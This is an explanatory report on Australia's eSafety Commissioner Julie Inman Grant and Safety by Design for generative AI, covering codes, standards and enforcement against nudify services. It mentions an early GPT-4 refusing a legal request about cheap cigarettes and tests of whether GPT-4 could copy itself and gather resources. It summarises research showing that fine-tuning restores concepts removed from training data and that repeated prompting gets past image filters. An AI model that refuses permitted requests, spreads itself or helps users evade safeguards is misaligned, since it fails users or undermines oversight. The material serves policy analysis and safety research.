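# Julie Inman Grant on Safety by Design for generative AI

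## Inman Grant, eSafety and the case for safeguards before release

Julie Inman Grant is Australia's eSafety Commissioner and runs eSafety, the independent government office that regulates online safety. Since early 2023 she has argued that companies building generative AI (AI that produces new text, images, audio, video or code on request) should work out what harm a product could do, and build in safeguards against it, before releasing it to the public. A safeguard here means any measure that makes a harmful use or output less likely; Inman Grant often says "guardrail". The general principle is called Safety by Design, and eSafety launched it in 2018, well before ChatGPT. Following it has been voluntary for most of that time. That may be changing, since the government put a Digital Duty of Care bill before parliament in October 2026, according to The Queenslander's *Watchdog warns kids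 at risk from surging AI deepfakes* (2026).

Inman Grant spent two decades in the technology industry she now regulates. According to *Our Commissioner*, eSafety's official biography, she began her career in the US Congress, then spent 17 years at Microsoft, where her last role was global director for safety and privacy policy. She then set up Twitter's policy and safety programs across Australia, New Zealand and Southeast Asia, and also worked for Adobe. She has been Commissioner since January 2017, although the Governor of New South Wales, introducing her at an event in 2024, gave the year as 2015, which is when the office opened. The government reappointed her for five years in January 2022, so her term is nearly over, and McConvey (2026), in *Australia could make eSafety a committee to handle enforcement*, already calls her the outgoing Commissioner.

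Inman Grant's case about AI draws heavily on her memory of being a young technology lobbyist in Washington in 1996. That year Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields online services from liability for what their users post. On a 2023 podcast from the United States Studies Centre, a research centre at the University of Sydney, she said she was among the people who shaped Section 230. She recalled that the industry truly believed too much regulation would stop the internet from reaching its potential. In *How a single letter changed the world*, a speech at Government House in Sydney, Inman Grant (2024) said it was probably "a little naïve" to have trusted such an untested industry to regulate itself.

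### What eSafety can do

Many of eSafety's powers under the Online Safety Act of 2021 start with a complaint, which comes only after somebody has encountered the material. An Australian can report cyberbullying of a child, serious abuse of an adult, or an intimate image shared without consent, and eSafety can order the platform to remove the material within 24 hours. When the Act took effect in January 2022, a company that failed to comply faced a fine of up to A$555,000, according to ZDNet's *Inman Grant's reappointment as eSafety commissioner comes with new powers*. Often an informal request is enough, and Inman Grant puts the success rate for child cyberbullying at about 90 percent. But eSafety told a federal inquiry into AI that it may be unable to seek the removal of a face swap or a fake dance video, however distressing, if the clip falls below the legal threshold, The Queenslander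 reported.

The Act also lets eSafety set rules for whole classes of service. An industry code is a binding set of rules that a sector drafts for itself, and the Commissioner registers it if it gives the community appropriate safeguards. If the draft falls short, she can write the rules herself as an industry standard. Inman Grant registered six of the first eight codes and rejected the two that covered messaging and file storage, as she recounts in *Safeguarding the future* (The Policymaker, 2023). Each breach of a code or standard can now cost a company up to A$49.5 million, according to *Swimming between the digital flags*, her June 2025 speech to the National Press Club.

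Compulsory reporting is a softer power. eSafety can make a company explain how it is meeting the Basic Online Safety Expectations, a government list of what online services ought to do. By July 2024 it had sent 19 such notices, covering 30 major services. A notice only compels a company to answer, and Inman Grant says any change in conduct afterwards comes largely from the threat to reputation and revenue. The power to compel answers is still useful. She told the United States Studies Centre podcast that of some 29 million reports of child sexual abuse made to the US clearinghouse in 2021, 27 million came from Meta and 160 from Apple, and she did not believe that Apple's number reflected what was on its services. eSafety had been asking some companies for six years which detection tools they used, but could not get full answers without a legal power.

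### Safety by Design

Inman Grant traces Safety by Design to security by design and privacy by design, in which engineers deal with a problem while they can still change the product cheaply. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Excerpts From a Conversation with Julie Inman Grant, Australia’s eSafety Commissioner*, she says she started with four principles and spent nine months working with industry to reduce them to three that both sides accepted.

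Service provider responsibility puts the burden of safety on the company rather than on the user or parent. User empowerment and autonomy means giving people control over what happens to them online, through tools such as parental controls and features that stop harassment. Transparency and accountability means that a company tells the public what it does about harm and whether it works. Responsibility is the most important of the three. Inman Grant argued in 2024 that if parents have to find and switch on 50 controls, the platform's makers have not used Safety by Design as a basic principle of development.

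eSafety backed the principles with self-assessment tools for start-ups and for larger firms, and with a checklist for venture capital investors. One of Inman Grant's favourite success stories comes from banking. People had been attaching abuse to the payments they sent former partners, child support included. Westpac applied the framework and used machine learning to detect the messages, and every major Australian bank followed, she says. It is a good story, though it is about repairing a service that was already running.

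Safety by Design did not bind companies. Inman Grant acknowledged in 2024 that it was not part of eSafety's legislation, and she doubted that companies would adopt it voluntarily.

### The argument about AI

Inman Grant and eSafety argue that the company that designs an AI system and profits from it should assess and reduce its risks before release, because a system is hard to take back once millions of people use it. In their view, companies are rushing AI to the public because the market rewards whoever gets there first. Social media companies did the same, and added safety measures piecemeal after people had been hurt. eSafety turned this argument into specific requests in a position statement in August 2023.

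In the year to May 2024, eSafety received 311 percent more complaints about the cyberbullying of children than in the same period four years earlier, and 242 percent more about intimate images. These increases are consistent with the argument that social media needed safeguards earlier. But complaints also rise as people learn that they can complain to eSafety, and sexual extortion, much of it by overseas criminal gangs, drove most of the increase in image complaints. The figures don't measure how much of the increase earlier safeguards would have prevented.

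How hard a release is to reverse depends on what the company has released. A firm that runs a chatbot on its own servers can change it overnight, and Inman Grant said in 2023 that firms were pulling products back and adding protections after release. An open-weight model is harder to withdraw because anyone can download and alter its files, and the copies stay in circulation. A fake sexual image of a schoolgirl is also hard to withdraw once her classmates have shared it. Inman Grant's metaphor of a genie that won't go back in the bottle fits these two cases much better than a hosted chatbot.

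Inman Grant sums up her complaint as "moving fast and breaking things", after Facebook's early motto. On the 2023 podcast, recorded soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, she used the phrase to warn that the industry had learned nothing from earlier generations of the web. In July 2024 she traced this flawed ethos back to the 1990s, called the rush to launch AI its latest example, and feared that the damage could be irreversible. In June 2025 she told the National Press Club that AI had "ratcheted up" the ethos and described harm that was already happening. She pointed to AI companions and nudify services, and said that not a week went by without a deepfake crisis in some Australian school, though she gave no count. She said Safety by Design was the exception. In ICMEC Australia's *Grok, guardrails, and the cost of ‘move fast’ AI* (2026), the head of a child-protection organisation made the same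 criticism of Grok, the chatbot on X, after reports of sexualised images of women and children.

On the podcast, Inman Grant said she had heard Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic say that developers began red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave, to find and fix its faults) only after things had gone wrong. She asked why they weren't doing it before releasing the system to the public. The transcript has "Chat GPT4", which conflates OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, released in November 2022, with its model GPT-4, released in March 2023. OpenAI had red-teamed at least GPT-4 before release. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes recruiting outside experts from August 2022, about seven months before launch. More than 50 took part. They attacked early versions, OpenAI added protections, and the testing resumed. An early version gave steps for making a dangerous chemical, which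 the launch version refused to do. OpenAI also measured an 82 percent fall, compared with GPT-3.5, in the model's tendency to comply with requests for prohibited content. The company had used outside red-teamers since the launch of its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

Applied to GPT-4, her question therefore rested on a mistake. A better question was whether the testing was enough, and some of the testers thought it wasn't. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that checked whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources, called the testing so far insufficient. Another red-teamer, Aviv Ovadya, concluded that "red teaming alone is not enough". The Federation of American Scientists quotes both. OpenAI conceded that the exercise did not cover every possible risk and that users could still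 trick the model into breaking its rules. It also matters who does the testing. According to an Edinburgh Futures Institute essay, engineers alone could not have made cars safe, because they needed people who knew what different human bodies can bear. OpenAI's list of its testers' main fields includes nuclear risk, chemistry, law, education and industry trust and safety, but it does not name child protection, which eSafety would probably have put near the top.

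Inman Grant acknowledges the dangers that occupied the Alignment Research Center. In the 2024 speech she mentioned the "long-term existential threat" from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work, and was glad that governments had noticed it along with the immediate harms. But her cases nearly always involve people whom someone has already hurt. When the president of the Royal Society of New South Wales asked whether her greatest nightmare was technology outpacing policy, she said it was instead that someone would come to eSafety for help and then take their own life. eSafety's powers fit this focus because they deal with online content and conduct. Testing before release would serve either concern, but testers would look for different things.

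### How far the seat belt goes

Inman Grant's favourite comparison is between the tech industry and carmakers before seatbelts were mandatory. She made it in a keynote for the G7 Safety Tech Summit, which she summarised in eSafety's *The tech industry’s 'seatbelt moment' is fast approaching*. The Safety Tech Network's *Australia’s eSafety Commissioner gives keynote address at G7 Safety Tech Summit* dates the event to November 2021, a year before ChatGPT. In the 1960s, the American lawyer Ralph Nader attacked carmakers for selling cars without basic safety features. The manufacturers protested that belts would cost too much and stifle innovation. Legislatures required them anyway, deaths fell, and carmakers now compete on safety ratings. InnovationAus' *Era of ‘tech exceptionalism’ must end* reported that she made the point more bluntly at the World Economic Forum, saying the era of "technological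 exceptionalism" had to end.

The seat belt comparison works well as a history of how an industry responds to regulation, but less well as a guide to what an AI company should do before release. A seat belt protects against one danger, which engineers understood and could measure, and which does not adapt to the belt. A general-purpose model has uses that nobody foresaw, and some of its users look for ways around the safeguards. Paul Röttger, who tested GPT-4 by asking it for things like terrorist recruitment messages and advice on self-harm, told Smith (2023), in *'The risk surface is massive'*, that developers were getting better at reducing known risks, but that unknown ones would emerge as more people used the models.

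Unlike seat belts in a car, safeguards can also make a model less useful. An early version of GPT-4 refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes, though the request was legal, and OpenAI had to train it to be less cautious.

Cars had been killing people for decades before legislators acted, and by Inman Grant's own account Nader's case rested on data about road deaths. Read strictly, the car example shows safety being added after people were harmed. Medicines, which she also mentions in The Policymaker, are the closer parallel. A manufacturer has to test a drug before selling it because nobody knows all of its effects, and has to keep monitoring it once patients are taking it.

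When the podcast's host asked how she would embed guardrails before release, Inman Grant began by conceding that nobody will ever anticipate every risk, because people are ingenious at misusing technology. She asks companies to assess some of the potential risks and try to engineer out misuse. That is a fairly modest demand, and it is reasonable even though some uses can't be foreseen, because many of the harms she describes were foreseeable. eSafety had published a brief on deepfakes when, she says, no mainstream outlet would pick up the story. Any sensible list of risks by 2023 would have included sexual images of children and instructions for self-harm, and the GPT-4 results are decent evidence that work before launch reduces such harms.

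Testing before release does much less for harms that nobody has listed, which have to be handled mainly through monitoring and repair. Inman Grant's proposals of October 2023 include regular evaluation, outside audits and channels for users to report problems, so she wants more than the slogan about acting first suggests. The slogan also doesn't specify who should do the checking. OpenAI picked GPT-4's testers, set the limits and decided when to launch, and Röttger was already uneasy in 2023 about private companies making such decisions with so little outside oversight. According to Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*, Inman Grant used a November 2026 statement marking ten years in the job to ask for regulators to have the skills and legal powers to examine AI systems themselves, arguing that a company's assurances cannot establish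 whether its safeguards work.

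## What eSafety asked AI developers to do in 2023

On 15 August 2023 eSafety published a position statement on generative AI, with a long list of measures companies could take to make their systems safer. The measures were voluntary, and eSafety did not propose that developers should need approval before releasing a model. Inman Grant promoted the measures as practical. In a letter that October to a New South Wales parliamentary inquiry, published as eSafety's *Submission No 29 Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2023), she described them as ones that industry "can adopt immediately".

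In eSafety's launch announcement, *New industry recommendations to curb harms of generative AI*, Inman Grant said her office had just received its first reports of students using AI to make sexually explicit content to bully other students. People had already alerted eSafety to child abuse material made with AI, and complaints about deepfake pornography were still few but increasing. She gave no totals. She also worried that police trying to identify victims would be unable to tell a real child who needed rescuing from a synthetic one.

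She said that relying only on regulation after the fact "could result in a huge game of whack-a-troll", a pun on the fairground game in which a new mole pops up whenever the player hits one. Her own removal powers face this problem, since a generator can replace a deleted image in seconds. She was saying that those powers wouldn't be enough, not proposing to give them up.

Inman Grant predicted that the harm would grow, and it has. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and works to have them removed, found more AI-generated ones in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. We can't tell from this how many of them the 2023 advice would have prevented, but there is now evidence about some of that advice.

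### One image generator, ten steps

eSafety built the statement around the life of a generative AI system, which it divided into ten steps. The first is the business case, when a company decides what to build and why. In the last, the system's output finds its way back into training data. According to the summary on eSafety's *Generative AI* page, companies should build in safety measures at every stage.

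For example, a small company that wants to sell an image generator to greeting-card designers would follow roughly these steps. When making its business case, it would ask who might misuse the product, budget for trust and safety staff, and consider whether the tool needs to produce realistic people at all. If cartoons are enough, limiting the tool to them would avoid a lot of trouble for very little money. The company would then gather images, recording where each one came from and getting informed consent for personal data, and filter out illegal and harmful material before using the collection.

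Next the company designs and trains the model, checking as it goes what the model has learned to draw. It fine-tunes the model, training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples to steer it away from sexual images of real people. Testers then try to make the model produce images it shouldn't. The company first releases the product to a small group of customers, with age assurance in place.

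After that, the safeguards have to work with real users. The company screens what people type, checks the finished images and marks them as AI-made. It also gives anyone who finds an abusive image a quick way to report it. Some of the cards end up on the open web, where this company or another collects them to train the next model. The marks also let a developer sort these synthetic pictures from photographs.

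The order matters because each safeguard has to deal with whatever the earlier ones missed. Many companies that sell image generators start partway through this sequence. They rent or download somebody else's model, so they cannot choose its training data. eSafety's guidance therefore covers the "downstream services" that build on a model as well as its original developer, but a downstream company can only add safeguards around the model it was given.

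### Filtering the training data

Developers can clean a dataset in several ways. They can compare each image with digital fingerprints of known illegal images, which finds only copies of those images. They can run a classifier, a program that estimates how likely an image is to belong to a category, and remove every image that scores above a chosen threshold. They can also check provenance, meaning where the data came from, and exclude a whole website without inspecting every image on it. Inman Grant complained at the launch that nobody had established the provenance of the huge datasets behind current AI.

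Suppose a hypothetical dataset has one billion images, of which 1,000 are illegal. A classifier that catches 99 percent of the illegal images leaves 10 in the dataset. If it also wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the lawful images, it discards about a million of those.

Losing a million images out of a billion would matter little if the errors were random, but they probably won't be. A filter looking for abuse is likely to wrongly flag beach photographs and medical images, and the model will then be worse at those. Only about one flagged image in a thousand is illegal. Staff can't sensibly review them all, so the company has to delete every flagged image and accept the loss of the lawful ones. A stricter threshold would catch some of the remaining 10 illegal images but remove even more lawful ones.

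Removing every illegal image from the training data still wouldn't solve the problem, because a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and lawful adult pornography may be able to combine the two. For this reason the child-safety organisations Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommend keeping images of children out of any dataset that includes adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow their recommendations.

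Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) were the first to test whether this works, in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. They first tried more than 20 automated ways of finding children in captioned images. The best one found 94 percent, which would leave millions of children in a dataset of the size developers commonly use. They then trained image generators from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. For legal and ethical reasons, they tested the generators on a harmless stand-in for abuse material, a child wearing glasses, and had human raters judge whether each picture showed one.

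Filtering made the stand-in only slightly harder to produce. A user needed at most 12 prompts to get one with high probability, though the children in the pictures looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered models. Filtering also made the models less useful, as they had more trouble drawing a playground, or a young woman when someone asked for a "mother".

Creţu and colleagues measure a safeguard by how many attempts a person needs to get past it. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. If a hypothetical safeguard stops 99 attempts in 100, r is 0.01, and a user who makes 299 attempts has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. An image takes seconds to generate on a graphics processor, so 299 attempts might take an evening.

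How much protection 299 attempts provides depends on whether anyone is monitoring the user. A company that runs the model on its own servers can notice repeated similar requests and close the account, and filtering gives it more time to do so. With an open-weight model, there is no account to close, and the user can fine-tune the model. When the researchers fine-tuned the filtered model on ordinary images of children, it needed roughly as few prompts as the unfiltered one. Fine-tuning could restore the missing concept even after a perfect filter. The researchers concluded that current methods of filtering out children give limited protection to closed models and none to open-weight ones.

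The evidence for text models is much more encouraging. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers filtered a language model's training data to remove knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, then tried to restore that knowledge by fine-tuning the finished model. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of this fine-tuning, and did better than models with other safeguards in all but one comparison. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, whereas it often undoes safeguards added after training.

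The difference probably comes from how much an attacker has to restore. Dangerous biology is a body of specialised facts, and a model that never learned them has to be taught them. An image generator trained without images of children has still learned faces, bodies, skin and light, so an attacker has little to add. If that's right, eSafety's advice to filter training data was sound, but filtering gives the least lasting protection against sexual images of children, the harm eSafety most wanted to stop. Developers should still remove illegal images, because a model can reproduce its training data and nobody should be copying those images anyway, but they shouldn't rely on filtering to protect a model after someone else has altered it.

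### Testing, and the law against it

eSafety asked companies to red-team their systems before deployment and to run routine stress tests with diverse teams. The case for diversity is practical. People think of the attacks that they have seen or suffered. A domestic violence worker will try things that would not occur to a machine-learning engineer, and a Vietnamese speaker may find that a filter built for English misses the same request in Vietnamese.

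The launch announcement also recommended "violet-teaming", an idea from Aviv Ovadya, the GPT-4 tester who thought red-teaming alone was not enough. Red-teamers look for ways a system could do harm, and violet-teamers then use the same system to build a defence for the people it could harm. If testers find that an image generator can produce convincing fake nudes of schoolchildren, a violet team might use it to help build a detector for schools and hotlines. Violet-teaming matters most when a company can't fix the fault completely, or when a competitor is about to release a model with the same fault.

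Staged release is a form of testing too. A company opens the product to a few hundred people, watches how they use it, fixes what it can, and then lets in more people. This can reveal misuse that no tester imagined, but it exposes some people to that misuse. A developer of an open-weight model can do the same by running the model as a hosted service before publishing the weights.

The law was a serious obstacle to all this for child sexual abuse material. A tester can only find out whether a model will produce it by trying, and may commit a crime if the model does. Britain's Home Office minister, Lord Hanson (2025), wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they tested for it. He said developers therefore could not tell when their safeguards had failed or verify that a repair had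 worked. A company can test something similar but lawful, as Creţu and colleagues did with the glasses, but it then has to guess how well the result applies to the illegal material.

The UK has since changed its law. Under section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, a minister can make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to the relevant offences. The offences cover child abuse images, extreme pornography and intimate images of adults made or shared without consent. The minister can charge fees, and can attach conditions to an authorisation or withdraw it. Testers have no defence until a minister makes the regulations and authorises the testers.

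In the government's announcement of the plan, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, ministers said they would be able to authorise AI developers and charities such as the IWF to carry out testing. They also cited IWF figures showing that reports of AI-generated abuse material had risen from 199 to 426 in a year. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners wanted the plan to go further. They had a point, since the power allows authorised people to test but does not require any developer to do so.

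Australia has gone less far. The independent MP Kate Chaney drafted the *Criminal Code Amendment (Using Technology to Generate Child Abuse Material) Bill 2025* to criminalise technology for generating child abuse material. It includes a defence for scientific, medical or educational research that the minister responsible for the Australian Federal Police has approved in writing. The Criminal Code already has a defence in much the same words for its offences about online child abuse material. A university could use that defence for a single study, but it is poorly suited to a company that wants to test every new version of a product before release, as eSafety recommends. Chaney's bill has not become law, and EducationHQ's *AI has entered online child sexual victimisation space* reported that she was still pushing for the change in 2026.

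In 2023 eSafety was asking companies to stress-test their systems when, in Britain at least, they could not run the most relevant test without legal risk. The fault lies more with criminal law than with the guidance. But a company that said it had tested for "child safety" could have tested much less than a parent would suppose.

### Limits on requests and outputs

The remaining safeguards work while somebody is using the product. A hosted image generator can check a request before it reaches the model, using a list of banned words or a classifier that assesses the meaning of the whole sentence. A word list needs little computing power but is easy to get around. The classifier catches more disguised requests, though it also blocks some innocent ones, such as a doctor's request for an anatomical drawing. A second classifier can check the finished image and block it, which catches harmful images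 produced by harmless-sounding requests.

A refusal can include a warning, which might tell the user that the request is illegal or point them to a support service. The warning may deter a curious teenager who hasn't thought about what he is doing to a classmate, but it seems unlikely to stop an organised offender.

Watermarks identify an image as AI-made, either visibly or in a pattern that only software can read. They are useful against deception, and they are also relevant to Inman Grant's worry about investigators. If every generator marked its output, police could set the synthetic images aside sooner and look for the real children. But offenders can choose tools that leave no mark, and have good reason to, so police could never treat an unmarked image as proof of a real child. A watermark also does little for a girl whose classmates are passing around a fake nude of her, because they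 may well know that it is fake.

For reporting, eSafety asked for real-time support for users and defined routes by which companies pass serious cases to police, support services or hotlines. In doing so, it acknowledged that some harm would get past every other safeguard. It made the same point a year later in *DISR AI submission Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high risk settings* (2024), written for the federal industry department, which listed assessing harms and engineering out misuse, and then "constant monitoring for unanticipated harms" after deployment.

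### The open-weight problem

Nearly everything in that last group depends on a company controlling the user's access to the model. In an open-weight generator, the request filter, the image filter and often the watermark are separate software that runs alongside the model, so a user who has the files can leave them out.

There is still a good case for releasing such models. A university or start-up can build on one without paying a large American company or depending on its goodwill. A hospital can run one on its own machines and keep patient data on site. Outsiders can examine the model instead of trusting the developer's account. Safety research also benefits. Creţu and colleagues ran their experiments on public datasets and the published design of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator. We would know less about whether filtering works if every developer kept its models and data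 closed.

eSafety did not tell developers to stop. It said it wanted to preserve the benefits of new tools, and its answer to the risks was to spread responsibility along the chain, from the original developer to the services that integrate a model or provide access to it. This makes sense, because altered models have to come from somewhere. A British government factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes a web page the IWF found, with links to models that offenders had adapted to produce the likenesses of 128 named victims of child sexual abuse. Somebody was hosting that page, and perhaps somebody else the models. A regulator can act against hosts.

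That answer doesn't cover a person who downloads a model from a respectable site and alters it at home, because no downstream service is involved. Protection then depends on what the developer left out of the model, and for images of children that protection is weak. Criminal law can still apply to that person. The same British Act creates an offence of making or possessing an image generator adapted for child sexual abuse material, with a sentence of up to five years in prison. The offence was not in force when the factsheet appeared in May 2026. The factsheet says it targets the people who adapt models and "will not criminalise AI developers".

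Some companies, including OpenAI, have also let customers fine-tune closed models on the companies' own servers. These companies can at least inspect the data that customers send, but they have to treat fine-tuning as another route to misuse.

### Advice without a pass mark

Inman Grant restated the guidance more firmly for a policy audience in her article for The Policymaker on 18 October 2023. She added food safety law to her comparisons with seatbelts and medicines, and wrote that "If you provide access to AI technology, you bear the responsibility" for making sure it does no harm. Read literally, that is a much tougher standard than the one in the position statement, where eSafety accepted that some harm would get through.

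The comparison with medicines also leaves out the regulator, which a drug company has to satisfy before it can sell a drug. eSafety asked AI developers for regular evaluation and third-party audits, but neither the article nor the launch announcement set a result that a model had to achieve or suggested that a bad audit should stop a release. A company could red-team its image generator, find that it produced fake nudes on one request in 50, release it, and truthfully say that it had followed the advice on red-teaming.

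One reason to start with advice was that nobody in 2023 had a reliable test for most of these harms, and a fixed pass mark might have been wrong within months. Advice was also quick to publish. But it works best on companies that already care about safety, and the makers of an app that creates fake nude images of classmates would ignore it. Inman Grant was already using binding codes for some of these harms. After Microsoft and Google announced that they were putting generative AI into search, she held back the search engine code until industry added protections against AI-generated abuse material.

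The Australian government considered going further by making safeguards compulsory for high-risk AI in general, a proposal eSafety addressed in a 2024 submission. According to EducationHQ, the government has since moved away from mandatory guardrails. eSafety updated its web page on generative AI in August 2026 and still presents the 2023 statement as its position, with Google Bard and DALL-E 2 among the examples of current products.

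## Binding rules for AI image tools

Some of the 2023 advice became law, starting with search engines. Industry associations had been drafting a search engine code since 2022, and asked eSafety to register a version on 31 March 2023. The draft did not deal with the generative AI that Microsoft and Google were adding to their search engines. Because a search engine that generates text and images can produce illegal material as well as find it, eSafety reserved its decision on 31 May (eSafety, 2023). Inman Grant asked for a revision within four weeks, according to iTnews' *eSafety rejects two sectors' commitments to reduce illegal and harmful content*.

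She registered the new version in September 2023, and it took effect in March 2024. Google, Bing and other search engines must now take steps to keep child sexual abuse material out of their results and stop people using their AI features to make synthetic versions of it, according to eSafety's *Search engines will need to take steps to tackle child sexual abuse*. AAP's *Search engine rules to ban AI generated abuse images* put the maximum fine at A$780,000 a day.

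The companies didn't resist much. A spokesperson for the Digital Industry Group, which counts Google among its members, told RNZ (2023) that industry had worked on "codifying best practices". If the code was mostly a record of what the large companies already did, they had to change little to comply, though it also stops them from quietly dropping those practices later. In Information Age's *New search engine rules to tackle AI and child abuse*, Inman Grant presented the code as a way to make companies responsible for Safety by Design before they release their tools. It came too late for the first of those tools, since Microsoft had put a chatbot into Bing in February 2023, 13 months before the code took effect.

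### The standard for websites, apps and AI models

When she sent the search code back, Inman Grant also rejected industry's draft for "designated internet services", a legal catch-all covering most websites and apps, online file storage, and many services that run or distribute AI models. She wrote the rules herself and signed eSafety's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024) on 19 June 2024. It came into force on 22 December 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Online Safety Industry Standard 2024 under the Online Safety Act 2021*. eSafety gave companies a grace period on enforcement until June 2025. The standard applies to a service based anywhere in the world, so far as people in Australia use it.

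Its strictest duties concern child sexual exploitation material and pro-terror material, both of which are class 1 material. The first includes offensive depictions of anyone who "appears to be" or "is described as" a child, so a company can't defend an AI-generated image by arguing that the child doesn't exist.

The main category for AI is the "high impact generative AI" service. It covers services that people can use to produce, roughly, explicit pornography or material so extreme that Australian classifiers would refuse to rate it, unless the service's controls make the risk of such output "immaterial". The small company that sells an image generator to greeting-card designers therefore avoids the longest list of duties if its safeguards reliably block explicit images. That is a sensible incentive, and probably the closest the standard comes to turning Safety by Design into law. But the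 standard sets no figure for "immaterial", so the company can't be sure whether a generator that fails once in 100,000 requests would stay out of the category.

A new service outside the category usually needs a written risk assessment before it opens to Australians. The assessors must consider any relevant Safety by Design guidance from government agencies, and a note to the standard gives the Commissioner as an example. Companies therefore now have a legal duty to consider advice like eSafety's 2023 guidance, though they don't have to follow it. Providers inside and outside the category must also reassess the risk before making a material change that could increase it.

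A company in the category must have systems that prevent its AI from producing the two kinds of material. It must regularly test its models for that risk and promptly act on the results. It must automatically detect child sexual abuse material in training data, users' requests and outputs. It must also make its output identifiable as AI-generated, for example by embedding a mark of origin, and warn Australians who seek out abuse images that accessing them is a crime. The company also needs enough qualified staff and an easy way for users to report problems. If it has a million or more monthly users in Australia, it must invest in better safeguards each year.

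Most of these duties have a counterpart in the 2023 guidance, but the standard does not require the outside audits that the guidance suggests. The company does its own testing, and eSafety can demand a compliance report at most once a year. The standard also gives testers no specific defence if a test produces illegal material, so the legal obstacle to red-teaming remains.

The lightest duties apply to a company that supplies trained models for other businesses to build into their products. Such an "enterprise" service is presumed to be low risk under the standard. The supplier mainly has to hand over documents on request and notify eSafety of changes that significantly increase the risk of explicit or illegal output. If it also runs a public chatbot, that is a separate service with its own duties. Oddly, the greeting-card company, which may have rented its model and never seen the training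 data, can have far heavier duties than the developer who chose the data.

### Sites that distribute models

The standard has a separate category for sites where users can upload AI models for others to download. Such a site must require account holders to promise, for every model they upload, that they have taken "appropriate steps" to minimise the risk that it will generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. The site must enforce that promise when it learns of a breach, and act when it learns that someone has used a model on the site to make such material. Users must also be able to report a model for what it produces, even if nobody has posted the output on the site.

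Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing models, changed its terms to include this promise after eSafety approached it. In a statement from eSafety (2025), Inman Grant presented the change as part of the office's wider action against consumer tools, "the underlying models that power them", and the platforms that host them.

eSafety can enforce the new terms against the site, but the terms don't require the site to test a model before hosting it. A developer that publishes a model on its own website, where nobody else can upload, falls outside the category.

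### Objections to the standard

The standard requires file-storage services and high impact AI services to detect known child sexual abuse images. Civil-liberties groups generally object to scanning duties because a provider can't find illegal files without examining everybody's. With end-to-end encryption, where only the users hold the keys, scanning may also weaken security for all of them. Under Inman Grant's final text, services don't have to take any measure that would create a "systemic weakness", add a new ability to decrypt messages or make encryption less effective. They must then take "appropriate alternative action", which the standard does not specify.

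This is a substantial concession on encryption, but it doesn't resolve the broader privacy objection, because storage companies that can read their customers' files still have to look for known abuse images. It also makes little difference to most AI image tools, since a company that generates images on its own servers normally has to read the request to fulfil it.

AI developers can object that they don't control every part of their systems, particularly if they have built on another company's model. A note in the standard acknowledges this and directs them to rely on whatever other safeguards they have. Their stronger objection is to the word "prevent", because no known safeguard stops every attempt. The standard exempts companies from detection measures that are not technically feasible, but it has no such exception for the duty to prevent illegal output. Read literally, that duty could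 put a company in breach over one illegal image. Elsewhere, the standard directs companies to reduce misuse, which suggests a less absolute reading, and eSafety's first warning under this duty went to a company with very weak safeguards.

Advocates of open-weight models fear that hosting sites would have to vet every upload and would turn away students and small laboratories. The standard avoids this by relying on promises and reports. Under the standard, what counts as "appropriate" also depends partly on the level of risk and the service's scale and reach. This is a reasonable compromise for the sites, but a student who uploads a model still has to guess which steps are enough.

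### Nudify services

eSafety first used the standard against an AI company in September 2025. It formally warned a British company that ran two of the world's most visited nudify sites, which together drew about 100,000 visits a month from Australia. A briefing for Senate hearings, in eSafety's *LOG 187 Document Set* (2026), describes services that lacked appropriate safeguards against child sexual exploitation material and advertised that they worked on "any girl". People had used them to make sexual images of Australian schoolchildren. In November the company withdrew three services from Australia.

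They came back. By May 2026 eSafety was reporting that a new owner had relaunched all three, this time with age checks.

That month the regulator ordered another service, which had 50,000 Australian visits a month, to introduce age assurance within 14 days. The service and two associated ones withdrew from Australia instead and said they would not return until they had age checks. In June eSafety issued a similar order to another service, which agreed to comply. By October, according to The Queenslander, eight of the most widely used services had either withdrawn from Australia or introduced age restrictions and stricter standards.

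In eSafety's *Another three ‘nudifying’ services go dark in Australia*, Inman Grant says nudify services have "absolutely no positive use case". A good counterexample is hard to think of, since an artist or fashion designer who has the subject's consent can use an ordinary image editor. If she is right, safeguards are the wrong remedy. A company can make a chatbot safer and still have a product, but a nudify service that refused to make fake nudes of real people would have nothing to sell. The government reached much the same conclusion in September 2025, when it announced it would legislate a ban.

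eSafety's existing powers fall well short of a ban. eSafety's *Enforcement actions and outcomes* shows that the 2025 warning rested on the standard, while the 2026 orders rested on a newer code that restricts children's access to sexual material. An age check may stop a 15-year-old boy from targeting a classmate. A 30-year-old man who wants to target a colleague will pass it. The Senate briefing concedes the point: the standard covers the generation of child sexual exploitation material, and the newer code covers children's access to explicit images of adults. eSafety can't use either to stop a service from generating fake nudes of adults, though it can seek the removal of a particular image.

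The figure of eight therefore includes both services that left and services that stayed and now check ages, and it doesn't show how many users moved to smaller competitors. The Senate briefing lists 55 reports of digitally altered intimate images in its latest reporting period, up from 25 a year earlier, but those numbers are small and predate the 2026 orders. The enforcement has made the best-known services harder for Australian children to use, but it is still unclear whether it has reduced the number of fake images.

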